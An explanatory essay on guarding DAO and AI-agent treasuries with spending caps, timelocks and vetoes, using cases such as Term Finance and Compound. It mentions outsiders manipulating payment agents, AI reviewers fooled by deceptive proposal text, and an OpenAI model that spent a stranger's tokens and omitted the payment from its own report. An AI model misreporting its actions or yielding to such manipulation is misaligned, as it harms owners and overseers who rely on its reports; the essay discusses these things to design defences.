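Smaller losses can add up too. In one set of scenarios in *Proof-Gated Signing*, an attacker's exchange took about 1.8% of every trade, within the tolerance for a single trade. At that rate, passing the whole $10 million through the exchange once would cost about $180,000. The wallet therefore needs a minimum return for each trade, measured against an independent price, and a budget for the total lost across trades. A $5,000 budget kept the attacker's gains below $4,800 in those tests, but the budget covered only one session, so an attacker who could wait for the next one would get a new budget.

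An approval that changes the spending cap can remove it completely. In FluxaPay, a user who reaches the cap can approve one extra payment or raise the limit, and setting the limit to zero turns the cap off. Someone who entered zero in an emergency to freeze the agent would instead let it spend without a cap. Circle confirms policy changes with a one-time code sent to the email address for the agent's session, which gives no protection if the agent can read that mailbox. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions. This is a sensible minimum, because anyone who can change the cap effectively controls the whole treasury.

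### The case for looser limits

Tight limits also cost money. Reppel and Nickerson give the example of an agent that finds a better yield at 3 a.m. and moves funds without waiting for approval. With a limit of $25,000 a day, the agent in the earlier example would need 400 days to move the whole treasury.

Waiting until morning costs little, though. If the better yield is two percentage points higher, $10 million earns an extra $200,000 a year, or about $180 in eight hours. Never moving the money would lose the full $200,000 each year, so a payment cap is the wrong limit for this job. The organisation could instead let the agent move larger sums among a few named lending services, as long as withdrawals can only go back to the treasury's own wallet. It would still need a ceiling on the amount held in each service, in case one fails, and a minimum return on any trade.

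Speed matters more when a market falls. KPK, which manages the Balancer DAO's treasury, describes in *rsETH Exploit* (2026) how it responded to an attack on another project in April 2026. It withdrew from one position, converted the proceeds to USDC and started the compulsory waiting period for leaving another. A tight cap on trades could have prevented these steps. KPK reported no losses, but it was describing its own work, and the treasury might have been fine without the steps.

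Price-based limits may also block legitimate trades when markets are moving fastest. *Proof-Gated Signing* tested 200 ordinary transactions, and 183 passed when the market price returned to the reference price after each one. Only 155 passed when the two prices drifted apart, and they could drift much further in a real crash.

A treasury could authorise an emergency exit in advance, allowing the agent to convert any amount into a named dollar-pegged token that stays in the treasury's wallet, with a wider price tolerance. With a 5% tolerance, a full sale triggered by a false alarm could lose $500,000, nearly seven times the $75,000 at risk from payments. Repeated false alarms would add to the loss, so a person should have to re-enable the exit after each use. Whether the exit is worth having depends on how volatile the treasury's holdings are. A treasury that already holds mostly dollar-pegged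 tokens has little need for it.

The hardest objection to answer is that every refusal of an honest payment gives someone a reason to ask for a higher limit. The loss budget alone refused nine of the same 200 transactions, in three of the five sessions. Pressure can also build suddenly. Nelson (2022), in *Solana DeFi platform votes to control whale account via ‘emergency powers’*, reports that in the first vote held by Solend, a lending service, members chose to give the developers power over the largest user's account. They feared that an automatic sale of about $20 million of the user's assets would cause chaos in the market.

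An organisation can always vote to remove a technical limit, but the wallet can make exceptions less damaging. With Safe's add-on, a payment above the limit goes to the signers, who can approve it without changing the limit. The organisation can pay a $60,000 invoice this way while the agent's cap stays at $25,000. Raising the cap to $60,000 instead would more than double the worst-case loss until someone lowered it again.

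### Holding payments and reversing them

Another option is to let payments leave the treasury's main program but hold them before they reach the recipient. Eyal and Sirer proposed this in July 2016, soon after the theft from The DAO, in Hacking Distributed's *A Decentralized Escape Hatch for DAOs*. Their design has three parts. A buffer holds every outgoing payment for a set time, such as 24 hours. A trigger reverses payments under precise conditions. An optional undo log records how to reverse them, so that the money goes back only to the people it came from.

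The trigger can be a fixed rule. Members of The DAO could exchange their tokens for ether, and Eyal and Sirer argued that a properly written rule requiring the two amounts to match would have stopped the theft. The trigger can also be a vote in which a set share of members, such as 53% or two-thirds, stops the payments. Feichtinger and colleagues note that a rule could also limit the total outflow over time. In the $10 million treasury, a limit on the combined payments of all eight agents would restore the overall bound that was lost when each agent had its own cap.

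Eyal and Sirer acknowledged that such rules are hard to write. The people who write them usually wrote the original program too, so they tend to miss the same problems both times. Running the checks also costs network fees, though very little compared with the $53 million theft Eyal and Sirer had in mind.

The two 2026 cases show that a buffer only helps if it covers the route the attacker uses. At Token of Power, a buffer on treasury payments alone would have caught nothing, because the attacker created new tokens and sold them to outsiders. The buffer would have had to hold new tokens too. At BarnBridge, the stolen money passed through one of the project's own programs on its way to the attacker. A buffer there might have caught it, and an undo log could have returned it to the 50 users, provided that the captured vote could not switch the buffer off. A fixed rule would also have had to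 trigger the stop, because a project where nobody voted against the attacker's proposal was unlikely to gather a majority to halt the payments.

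## Putting a delay between approval and payment

A timelock only postpones a payment, so three conditions must hold for it to protect a treasury. Someone must notice a bad payment and respond before the wait ends, they must be able to cancel it or withdraw their own money, and the payment must not be able to shorten the wait. BarnBridge apparently had a two-day timelock, but it made no difference because nobody responded. None of the three conditions held in the August 2026 theft from Term Finance.

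### Term Finance: a seven-day wait that lasted no time

Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum built by Term Labs, ran pooled funds called vaults. Depositors received shares in a vault, and outside specialists called curators decided where to lend the money. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) says Term's documentation described a seven-day timelock on changes, during which depositors could vote to veto them.

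This was opt-out approval. *Term Finance* (Sawinyh, 2026) quotes the notice on every routine change, under which the change would go ahead unless depositors voted yes to veto it. This was sensible because curators change settings constantly and hardly any depositors vote, so requiring a quorum would have left the vaults unable to change anything.

On Monday 17 August, someone put about 0.5 ether (roughly $1,000) into one of the vaults. Minutes later they submitted a proposal with the usual notice copied onto it. Its payload contained 17 actions and included the address that would collect the money six times. The proposal was public for six days, but only the attacker voted. Voting closed early on Sunday 23 August, and twelve seconds later the attacker executed it and took 2,842 ether. Within half an hour, a second wallet took $1.68 million in dollar-pegged tokens from five other vaults, using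 proposals that were titled with three dots and had been public for two days. Losses totaled about $8.5 million.

The seven-day timelock should have held the ether until 30 August. But Term's software stored the length of the wait as a setting that an approved proposal could change immediately. The attacker's payload first set it to zero, so the remaining actions passed through the queue without waiting. Sawinyh found in the blockchain's records that the setting was still seven days just before the theft.

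A timelock should apply its current delay to any change that would shorten that delay, let someone bypass the queue, or remove whoever can cancel queued actions. The delay also needs a maximum, because a very long one would freeze the treasury.

An intact timelock would have given depositors another week to withdraw, but it might not have saved the deposits, since six days of publicity had produced no response. Some of the people with money at risk had little reason to be watching Term, because they had deposited with another project, Tori Finance, whose curator had placed some of their money there. The vault that served them accounted for $454,000 of the loss, which Sawinyh reports Tori's team promised to cover.

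### One stake, two percentages

Sawinyh stresses that the attacker held only 0.017% of the ether vault's shares. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) says the same stake was about 91% of the votes. Both figures are right because depositors received shares automatically but could vote only after converting them into a separate token, and almost none had done so. The vault had about 2,838 shares, of which holders had converted 0.535, including the attacker's 0.485.

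The two analyses still disagree about how the proposal passed. Sawinyh describes opt-out approval, in which silence was enough and no majority was needed. BlockSec describes an ordinary majority vote that the attacker won. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, agrees with BlockSec and reports that the vote required 50% support and 5% participation. Five percent of the converted shares was less than 0.03 of a share.

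The majority reading fits the attacker's behaviour better, because someone relying on silence would have had no reason to convert shares and vote. The same voting system probably let depositors veto curators' changes and could also pass proposals of its own by majority. The attacker's proposal probably needed a majority but carried the notice meant for vetoes. If so, a depositor who voted yes to object, as the notice instructed, would have voted for the theft.

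Depositors had lost the vote from the start because the software took its snapshot when the proposal appeared, so they could not respond by converting more shares. Everyone else together had 0.05 votes against the attacker's 0.485. Sawinyh reasonably asks who was supposed to be watching the queue, but a watcher could only have told people to withdraw, since BlockSec found no guardian and no other way to cancel the proposal.

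Nobody outside Term knows whether it meant to let strangers create proposals. The curator's address had created all four earlier proposals on that vault, and Sawinyh could not establish how a new wallet was able to create the fifth. Part of the answer, which Anmol provides, is that the minimum voting power needed to propose was zero. That could have been a choice or an oversight. Rekt's *Term Labs* raises the same doubt about the power to change the timelock. The closest the company has come to an explanation is a technical analysis summarised in OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026). The analysis confirms that the proposals cut the delay to zero, but the summary doesn't mention who was allowed to propose. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no full post-mortem.

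Pahari and colleagues had already identified restricting who can propose changes as the condition that makes opt-out approval safe, and other vaults apply it. At Exponent's vaults, managers propose changes and depositors vote on them before a timelock starts. *Re7 Labs Vaults Now With Trustless Guardian Using Aragon* describes a guardian vote in which depositors can veto pending changes to a vault. Someone who captured a vote limited to vetoes could block the curator's changes but could not take the money. According to BlockSec, Term's voting body could also upgrade the vault.

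### How long the wait should be

Term's timelock was long for a DAO. Among the DAOs with on-chain voting that Pahari and colleagues examined, the longest delay after approval was three days, and nine had no delay. The data are from May 2024, so some settings will have changed. BonkDAO still had no delay in 2026.

DAOs do use the delay to cancel proposals that have passed. Pahari and colleagues note that Aave had cancelled nine, though they don't say how many were dangerous. Users who want to withdraw their money instead need a delay long enough to do so. Sentora, an investment firm that monitors such delays for its own positions, gives the example in *Governance as an Attack Surface* of a position that takes ten days to unwind, for which a seven-day delay is too short.

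The right length for the delay also depends on who has to respond. IPOR, which makes vault software, recommends long timelocks for vaults open to the public, because scattered depositors cannot quickly organise a veto. It considers very short delays, or none, acceptable for vaults with a few large depositors who can talk to each other directly. That seems right about coordination, but a short delay can expire while those depositors are asleep or away from work. If they stop work at 6 p.m. on Friday and return at 9 a.m. on Monday, they are away for 63 hours. A payment that enters a 48-hour timelock when they stop work goes out before they return, while a 72-hour timelock gives them nine hours on Monday to veto it.

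Part of the delay may be more useful before the decision than after it. In the July 2024 attack on Compound, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, after two similar proposals had failed and opponents had probably relaxed. A timelock after such a vote gives people time to see the result, but they can't vote again. Pahari and colleagues found three DAOs that extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and one that accepts only "no" votes on the final day.

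MakerDAO, now called Sky, has changed its delay several times. At the start of 2020 it had none, and its members voted down a proposal for a 24-hour delay. The Block (2020) quotes Mariano Conti, then MakerDAO's head of smart contracts, as saying the engineers had thought a bug in the new system "much more likely than a governance attack". A delay slows bug fixes as well as thefts, so having none was a reasonable choice for a new system.

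By that October the delay was 12 hours. Then a team called BProtocol took a flash loan of about $7 million in MakerDAO's governance token and used it to swing a vote in its own favour (CoinDesk, 2020). This showed that borrowed tokens could decide a vote, although the proposal wasn't a theft and MakerDAO later said it might have passed anyway. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) proposed raising the delay to 72 hours to give members time to react to an attack. MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020) confirms that the change passed.

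The longer delay was a stopgap, because it did not prevent borrowed votes. MakerDAO proposed stopping voters from locking and unlocking tokens in the same block, which would make a flash loan useless. The delay has since come down. Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) gives it as 30 hours, and in April 2026 Sky (2026) polled its members on raising it from 24 hours to 48. The organisation has run a timelock for years with a great deal of money at stake, and it still hasn't settled on how long the delay should be.

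### Which of an agent's payments can wait

An AI agent can decide on a payment and send it within seconds. A timelock delays the payment so that people have time to intervene, and for most payments the delay causes little trouble. Salaries, grants and supplier invoices have due dates, so an agent with a two-day timelock can queue them two days early. A first payment to a new supplier can wait too. Changes to payees, limits or permissions should always wait, since they determine what the agent can do afterwards.

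A few payments are useless if delayed. An agent that buys data to finish a task needs it immediately, and a borrower whose collateral is losing value may have only hours to add more before the lender sells it. Data purchases are usually small, but collateral payments can be large. Because collateral goes to a known destination, the organisation can approve that destination in advance and let the agent choose only when to pay and how much, up to a limit.

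MakerDAO set up a fast route of this kind beside its slow one. Members capped how much of its dollar-pegged token, DAI, people could borrow against each type of collateral, and raising a cap normally took a vote followed by the delay. MakerDAO then introduced a program that let anyone raise a cap immediately, within bounds that members had voted on. For one type of collateral, MakerDAO (2020) proposed a maximum of 50 million DAI, with 5 million available at a time and at least 12 hours between increases. Reaching the maximum from zero would have taken at least four and a half days. Because of these bounds, MakerDAO didn't have to trust whoever used the program.

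The $10 million treasury could use the same arrangement for its agent. The agent pays known suppliers immediately from a small wallet it controls, which a fixed program refills up to the daily allowance. The rest of the money stays behind a timelock, where the agent can queue a payment but cannot send it. If the allowance is $25,000 a day, an outsider who manipulates the agent can still take up to that much each day, but a $2 million transfer would wait in the queue, where people could find it.

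Several details decide whether this works:

- The wallet should choose the route from the amount, the payee and the type of action. If the agent can mark a payment as urgent, so can anyone who manipulates the agent.
- Any edit to a queued payment should restart the clock. Otherwise the agent could change the recipient an hour before the end, after the reviewers had finished with it.
- A program outside the agent should announce each queued payment. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's tokens left the payment out of its own report.
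- The queue needs a ceiling on its total value. If nobody reviews it, a timelock alone puts no limit on the loss.

Approving a new payee deserves as much attention as approving a large payment, because once the waiting period ends, the agent can pay that address every day, up to its allowance, without another delay.

### A longer queue needs a longer wait

DAOs usually vote on a handful of proposals at a time. An agent can queue hundreds of payments in a minute, and a wait that is ample for ten of them may be far too short for two hundred. In rough terms:

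*Delay needed = time until someone looks + actions queued ÷ actions reviewed per day + time to cancel*

Suppose one person reviews payments for six hours a day and spends 15 minutes on each, which makes 24 a day. Suppose also that it takes half a day before they start and half a day to gather the signatures for a cancellation. A two-day timelock then leaves one day for reading:

| Actions queued at once | Delay needed | Left unread by a two-day timelock |
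|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 days | 0 |
| 48 | 3 days | 24 |
| 100 | 5.2 days | 76 |
| 200 | 9.3 days | 176 |

If one of the 200 is a theft and the reviewer reads them in random order, they have a 12% chance of reaching it in time. Synthetify's attacker needed only about 20 spam proposals because nobody was reading the proposals.

If an agent consistently queues payments faster than its reviewer can read them, a longer delay only postpones the point at which reviews come too late. Suppose the agent queues 30 payments a day and the reviewer reads 24, so the backlog grows by six a day. After about six days, the reviewer is reaching new payments too late to cancel them. A seven-day timelock postpones that point to about the 26th day.

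Reading each action separately may not be enough either. At Term, the last 14 actions were dangerous because the first three had removed the delay. Twenty actions form 190 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. No reviewer will check all those pairs by hand, but software can simulate the whole queue in order.

AI readers can shorten the work. The system that Cai and colleagues built takes about nine seconds per proposal, so it could sort 200 in half an hour. At its false-alarm rate of about 7%, it would flag about 14 harmless payments, which would take a person three and a half hours to examine. Those rates come from DAO proposals, though, and the system did much worse on descriptions written to deceive it. An agent under an outsider's control could write such descriptions.

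It is safer to limit the agent's waiting payments to the number that reviewers can check before the timelock ends. In the example, the limit would be at most 24 payments for a two-day timelock, if they can all arrive together. Routine payments such as a payroll can count as one action if a program checks every recipient and amount against an approved list.

The organisation must also decide what happens to a payment that nobody has reviewed by the end of the delay. A timelock that releases the payment unless someone cancels it is a form of opt-out approval, with the weakness that Term's depositors discovered. That may be acceptable for a small invoice from an established supplier. For new payees and large sums, the payment should lapse unless a person has confirmed it. If reviewers are overloaded, payments will then be late, but the organisation will still have the money.

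### Emergency routes

People eventually want a way around any delay, and attackers can use that route too, as one did at Beanstalk. A treasury's real delay is therefore the delay on the fastest route to its money, even if its timelock sets a longer one.

In October 2020, MakerDAO voted to raise its delay to 72 hours and to stop members from using two emergency powers without waiting. One power froze the prices that the system relied on. The other stopped liquidations, the forced sales of collateral that protect a lender when a loan goes bad. Neither power paid anybody, but MakerDAO feared that an attacker with flash-loaned votes could use them to do damage. The change meant that members would also have to wait 72 hours to use either power in a real emergency. MakerDAO planned to restore immediate use of both once it had blocked borrowed votes.

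Having no emergency route is also dangerous. About an hour and a half after the theft began, Term's curator filed a proposal to shut down the drained ether vault, but Sawinyh pointed out that the proposal would have to pass through the same veto window the attacker had waited out. Term seems to have found a quicker way, because The Defiant's *Term Finance Permanently Shuts Meta Vaults After Exploit* cites a same-day update announcing the shutdown, but the $8.5 million was already gone by then.

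The usual compromise is to let people stop a system immediately but require a delay before it restarts. Under Lido's *DeFi Wrapper roles and permissions*, a set of rules for pooled deposits, an emergency committee can pause deposits at once, but resuming them goes through the timelock. ChainSecurity's *Sky Protego Audit* describes an even narrower power at Sky, a tool that cancels a queued action without waiting. Each copy of the tool can cancel only the action its creator named when making it.

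An agent's emergency powers should be about as narrow. There is little risk of theft in letting it pause its own payments or cancel something it has queued. But if it could pay outsiders without delay whenever it detected an emergency, anyone who convinced it that there was one could trigger an immediate payment. If an emergency requires moving money, such as adding collateral, those transfers need their own cap and a fixed destination, and the cap should not reset until a person has reviewed what happened.

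Pauses need limits as well. A lender that stops liquidations while prices fall can lose more than a thief would have taken, and an agent that freezes all payments on the last day of the month stops payroll. A pause can expire after a day or so unless a person renews it. When it expires, each queued payment should resume with the review time it had left when the pause began. If expiry released queued payments immediately, an attacker would only have to wait for it.

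## Giving someone the power to stop a payment

A timelock does little for a treasury unless someone can cancel the payment. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, 38 let someone cancel a proposal after it appears. In 15 of the 48, however, no trusted party could stop a malicious one. (Some of these let the proposer cancel, but a thief has no reason to.)

The main evidence for a veto comes from the same researchers. They found that five of ten token-buying attacks failed, and in all five a trusted party could refuse the proposal. Among the five successful attacks, they mention a veto holder only at Yuan Finance, and that holder didn't act. If the other four victims had no veto holder, attacks failed at five of the six organisations with a veto and at none of the four without one. If vetoes made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 42.

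Ten cases are still very few. DAOs that appoint a guardian are probably more careful in other ways too, and a proposal that someone could have vetoed may have failed for another reason. The veto clearly mattered at Venus, a lending service, where the veto holder cancelled a proposal to take control of the treasury even though most of the votes cast were in favor.

Indexed Finance, where members outvoted one attacker and paid off another, fits this pattern less well. Members learned of the first attempt only because a blackmailer exposed it. According to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*, someone noticed the proposal to drain the remaining $90,000 and demanded a share in return for silence. The attacker apparently refused, so the blackmailer told a former contributor, Laurence Day, who alerted 30,000 followers.

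Feichtinger and colleagues add that the attacker sold the tokens before voting ended, which left the attacker with less than the minimum voting power a proposer needs. Anyone could then have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did. A veto open to everyone only helps if someone knows they can use it.

According to The Block's *Indexed DAO to distribute remaining treasury after defeating hijack attempts*, the second attacker asked for $17,000, then settled for $10,000 with four hours left before the defenders' deadline. Control of the treasury passed to a multisig held by Day, founder Dillon Kellar and a pseudonymous cofounder, who could then refuse any later payment.

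If the attack on Indexed Finance is one of the five that failed, and Indexed Finance had no trusted veto holder, then attacks failed in four of the five cases with a veto and one of the five without. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so the evidence is weak.

A better argument for a veto than a count of cases is that voters without one have to defeat every malicious proposal at their own expense, as Pahari and colleagues point out, because an attacker only has to win once. Indexed Finance faced two attempts in a week, and Compound faced three in under three months.

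### Compound: two defeats and a late win

On 6 May 2024 a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys proposed moving 92,000 of Compound's governance tokens, COMP, from its treasury into an investment vault that the group controlled. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, which Compound paid for security advice, warned members the next day. *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* reports that five wallets had just delegated more than 228,000 votes to the proposal's author. The group then had 325,333 votes, about 81% of the quorum. Members cast nearly 807,000 votes, 88% of them against, and Humpy withdrew the proposal.

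A second attempt in July also failed, with 83% against. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* (alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues), from the governance-security firm Blockful, suggests that this attempt was bait, meant to show how many votes the defenders could gather. Nobody has confirmed this, but the third proposal used the kind of information such a test would have provided.

The proposal appeared on 24 July and asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. Voting ran from late on Thursday to Sunday, and Lewellen warned that many members would be away for the weekend. With 34 minutes left, the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favour, less than a third of the 400,000 it needed. It then received another 563,591. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, a margin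 of 48,555.

Pahari and colleagues traced the winning votes to 29 wallets. The wallets had received 563,790 COMP from exchanges over four months and had borrowed another 118,089 from Compound's own lending service. Members had suspected a holding of about 325,000. Nearly twice that many votes were cast against the proposal, so the defenders had reason to feel safe. They had also relaxed somewhat since May, when about 710,000 votes went against the first proposal. The same opposition in July would have won by roughly 28,000 votes.

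The $24 million payment also put Compound's later votes at risk. Wintermute, a trading firm that takes part in those votes, had warned that the Golden Boys' multisig would get the votes of any tokens placed in the vault. Blockful estimated that the payment would raise the group's share from 6% to 11% of all COMP, or about 1.1 million votes. Turnout had last reached a million votes in December 2022, so the group could probably have won any later vote.

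Compound had no guardian who could cancel the payment. An hour after the vote, one member filed a counterproposal. According to Haig in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*, it would have moved Compound to a new voting program that ignored the delegate behind Humpy's proposal. Blockful calculated that the counterproposal's snapshot would come only hours before the group could use its new votes.

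That gave the defenders something to bargain with. On 29 July Bryan Colligan, Compound's head of business development, proposed paying 30% of the project's current and future reserves to people who staked COMP, on condition that Humpy cancelled the payment that day, which Humpy did. As at Indexed Finance, the defenders recovered control by threatening a drastic vote of their own and offering the attacker something in return.

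### Was it an attack?

Lewellen called the third proposal an apparently malicious attempt to steal funds. Humpy replied that theft was impossible because the money would go into a trust arrangement with restricted actions. Wintermute answered that only the Golden Boys' multisig could release the money, so Compound could vote to get it back and still not receive it. Humpy had named someone who posts as Ogle as one of the multisig's signers, but Ogle hadn't known about the vote. Ogle thought the group was "self-serving" but doubted that it meant any harm.

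Similar arguments had come up elsewhere. Protos' *Maker DAO drama flares amid proposal to tackle ‘governance attack’* discusses whether such cases are attacks or activist investing, and describes a group that in 2023 bought into DAOs whose treasuries were worth more than a controlling stake cost. Shareholders do much the same with undervalued companies.

The case for intervening at Compound was strong, mainly because the withdrawal terms let only the recipient, not the members, end the investment. A bad investment on those terms justifies a veto even if the proposer is sincere. The late votes are a weaker reason to intervene, since buying tokens and voting at the end broke no rule.

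A guardian would have had to make this decision against a majority of the votes cast. If its mandate is only to stop "malicious" proposals, it has to judge motives, and even informed people disagreed about those here. An organisation could instead write down grounds that a reader can check in the payload, such as an irreversible transfer or a change in who controls the treasury. The guardian could then leave the merits of an investment to the voters.

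### The guardian Compound created

Compound gave the new veto to an existing multisig, whose signers could already pause the lending service in an emergency. The veto was set to expire on 17 February 2025. Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) shows that nobody proposed renewing it until 26 March. Proposals took about a week to go through, so probably nobody held the veto for about six weeks, less than a year after the attack.

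Members then made the job more formal. *Formalizing the Community Multisig* (cylon, PGov and RexShinka, 2025) proposed paying eight signers $1,500 a month each and a quality engineer $2,000 a month, a total of $84,000 for a six-month trial. The signers would identify themselves to one another and take regular tests of how fast they could sign. The proposal passed. A year at that rate would cost $168,000, or 0.7% of what Compound nearly lost in one vote.

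In February 2026 members approved the Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026), which keeps the role in place until February 2030. The extension makes another accidental gap unlikely, but signers who perform badly could stay for years unless someone replaces them.

Compound also tried to raise turnout. According to a working group's report on Goverland, a website that tracks DAO votes, the DAO delegated 250,000 votes to eight active participants. Average turnout rose from 508,000 to 713,000 votes. Even if all 713,000 had opposed Humpy's third proposal, it would have lost by only about 31,000. Higher turnout reduces how often a veto is needed, but doesn't replace it.

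### Two ways to deal with late votes

One remedy is to extend the vote when a proposal reaches its quorum late. OpenZeppelin offers a ready-made module that guarantees a minimum voting period after quorum is reached, and Compound adopted it through ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025). The module would have applied to the July vote, which reached its quorum in the last 34 minutes. The defenders would then have needed about 49,000 more votes. They might well have found them, since they had gathered about 76,000 more votes in May than they did in July.

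An extension tied to the quorum doesn't cover every late change. Where abstentions count toward the quorum, a vote can reach it on the first day, and the lead can still change at the end. Extending the vote whenever the lead changes in the final hours would cover this case. The number of extensions would need a limit, or two large holders could keep the vote open for weeks.

The other remedy, which Lido uses for votes by its token holders, is to allow only votes against a proposal on the final day. Anyone with a large block of votes in favour then has to cast them while opponents can still respond. The drawback is that a large opponent can defeat an honest proposal at the last minute, when its supporters can no longer respond. For a treasury, wrongly rejecting a proposal usually does less harm than wrongly approving one, because the proposer can try again next week.

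An objection-only period suits grants and other payments that can wait. An extension is fairer when rejection would also do damage, such as when members are voting on a repair. A Compound proposal listed on Goverland combines the two ideas for routine changes to its lending markets. A council would make the changes, and token holders would have three days to object. A change would fail if 400,000 votes opposed it, and 200,000 opposing votes would extend the objection period by another three days.

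One DAO in Pahari and colleagues' sample hides the running total until voting ends. Hiding it would also make it harder for voters to assume they have already won, but the defenders at Compound would then have learned even later that they were losing.

Late voting remained a problem in 2026. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* reports that in October an attacker won a last-minute vote at Hifi Finance, a lending project. The attacker created 25 million governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral was moved. The article's only source is a blockchain researcher who posts as Spreek.

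### Warnings with and without a veto

A warning may be enough if the proposer is honest. OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* describes a routine review that found an error in another Compound proposal. The sponsor cancelled the proposal, which saved $120,000 in COMP. OpenZeppelin also presents the Humpy episode as an attack it helped prevent. Blockful disagrees, since OpenZeppelin had warned members in May but hadn't pushed for stronger safeguards. Both firms work in this business, but the dates support Blockful because Compound had nearly three months' notice and still had no guardian.

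A warning led to action at Reserve's hyUSD, the dormant fund where token holders outvoted an attacker in February 2026. According to Hypernative, its monitoring software treated proposals to change the fund's programs as more urgent than routine ones, and this proposal pointed to a program that had no history and that nobody had discussed. About $80,000 in deposits was at risk, along with governance tokens staked on the fund. Hypernative sold the monitoring, so its account is weak evidence that monitoring usually works.

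Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, reported a similar success that August. It said it had spotted a proposal threatening a DAO's $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours left and had helped to neutralise it (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*), but Binance is the only source for this account.

Moonwell, a lending service, had a guardian when an attacker tried to take over one of its branches in March 2026. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026) reports that the attacker spent about $1,800 on tokens and put roughly $1.08 million at risk. A day before voting closed, 68% of votes were against the attacker's proposal. According to DL News, Blockful still urged the guardian to act, because the attacker might have more tokens in unknown wallets.

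That was good advice after Compound, where members had identified less than half of the votes that beat them. A guardian who waits for the final count may have little time left to collect signatures. Cancelling a proposal that would have failed anyway does almost no harm, so a favourable tally is a poor reason not to cancel. Both reports date from before the vote closed, and there seems to be no later account of how it ended.

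YAM Finance has faced two known governance attacks. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) describes the first, which the team noticed after two days and stopped before it reached the $3.1 million treasury. The second put about $337,000 at risk. Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026) says that the attacker had enough votes to meet the quorum alone. That report came out on 2 September, while the vote was still open, and the outcome of the vote is unclear, so it can't be counted as a success for either side.

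### Who should hold the veto

**Founders** know the project and can often act within hours, as YAM's did in 2022. They can also use a veto to protect their own position. On the weekend of that first attack, YAM's members were arguing over whether to let token holders redeem their share of the treasury. The plan had won more than 54% in an initial vote, but critics said it had skipped the usual procedure. A founder with a veto could block such a plan and give procedure as the reason. Founders also leave projects, and a veto that depends on them may disappear without anyone noticing.

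**A multisig with elected or paid signers** spreads the power. SuperRare, a digital art market, elects its signers and checks their identities, which Pahari and colleagues note would allow the DAO to prosecute a dishonest one. The number of signatures needed to cancel a payment matters a good deal. Suppose there are five signers. Each has a 70% chance of responding to a theft in time and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless payment, independently of the others:

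| Signatures needed to cancel | Chance of stopping a theft | Chance of stopping a harmless payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.1% |

Sending money commonly requires three signatures out of five, but under these figures two out of five works better for stopping a payment. The chances are invented and matter less than the pattern, since absent signers can prevent a cancellation just as dishonest ones can. With a threshold of three, an attacker succeeds if any three signers are bribed, asleep or on holiday, while a threshold of two means four must fail to act. If one signature is enough, all five must fail to act, but anyone who wants to delay the payroll needs to persuade only one signer.

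**Depositors** can hold a veto over decisions that affect their money. Lido, which pools users' ether and gives them a token called stETH in return, introduced this kind of veto, called dual governance, in 2025. Depositors who object to a decision by the governance-token holders lock up their stETH. At launch, the wait before a decision took effect began to lengthen once objectors had locked 1% of all stETH. If the locked share reached 10% and the dispute continued, decisions stayed frozen until the objectors had withdrawn their ether.

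An attacker who buys Lido's governance token doesn't gain any stETH, so controlling the vote doesn't give them control of the veto. But to use the veto, depositors have to hear about the problem and lock up their tokens, and small depositors may leave it to others. At Term Finance, depositors had a window to object, but nobody used it. A large depositor can also delay a decision that everyone else wants. A high threshold means they need to lock up more tokens to do this, but it also makes an honest veto harder to organise.

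**An automated monitor** runs at all hours and can't be bribed, and it can easily recognise some thefts. Hypernative points out that BonkDAO's treasury sent nearly its entire balance to a wallet it had never paid before. A fixed program could hold any payment like that for a person to examine. It would also hold an honest transfer to a new treasury wallet, and it would miss a theft that looked like an ordinary payment. If an outside company runs the monitor, that company also gains the power to freeze the organisation's money.

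These drawbacks don't rule out a veto. For a treasury too large to leave to a vote, the best arrangement is probably a small multisig with paid signers, where a monitor alerts the signers and only a few of them need to agree to cancel a payment. Depositors need a separate veto over decisions that can affect their money.

### An AI agent as the guardian

An AI agent could fill the gap between a fixed monitor and people who may be asleep. The most important safeguard is to give it only the power to stop payments. ENS, which manages names for blockchain addresses, has used a suitable design. Its voting program could cancel a proposal, but only through the same slow process as a malicious proposal. As a stopgap, ENS delegated 3.8 million votes to a program that could only vote against proposals, and then planned a veto contract controlled by a security council. Blockful reports that the council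 went live in July 2024.

Someone who manipulated an agent behind either program could get a legitimate payment rejected or a theft ignored, but couldn't send money anywhere. Some guardians have more power. OpenZeppelin (2020) audited an early version of Compound's voting system whose guardian could cancel proposals and also take over the timelock. An organisation should check what a guardian's key can do before giving that key to an agent.

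If an agent that can only stop payments misses a theft, the treasury is about as safe as it would be without the agent, unless people have stopped checking because they rely on it. If the agent stops a legitimate payment, the usual result is a delay, which can do serious damage. Boardroom recounts how a faulty update to Compound's price source disabled one of its lending markets in 2022. Reversing the update took at least a week because it had to go through the full voting process. If a guardian had wrongly cancelled the reversal, members would have had to restart that process.

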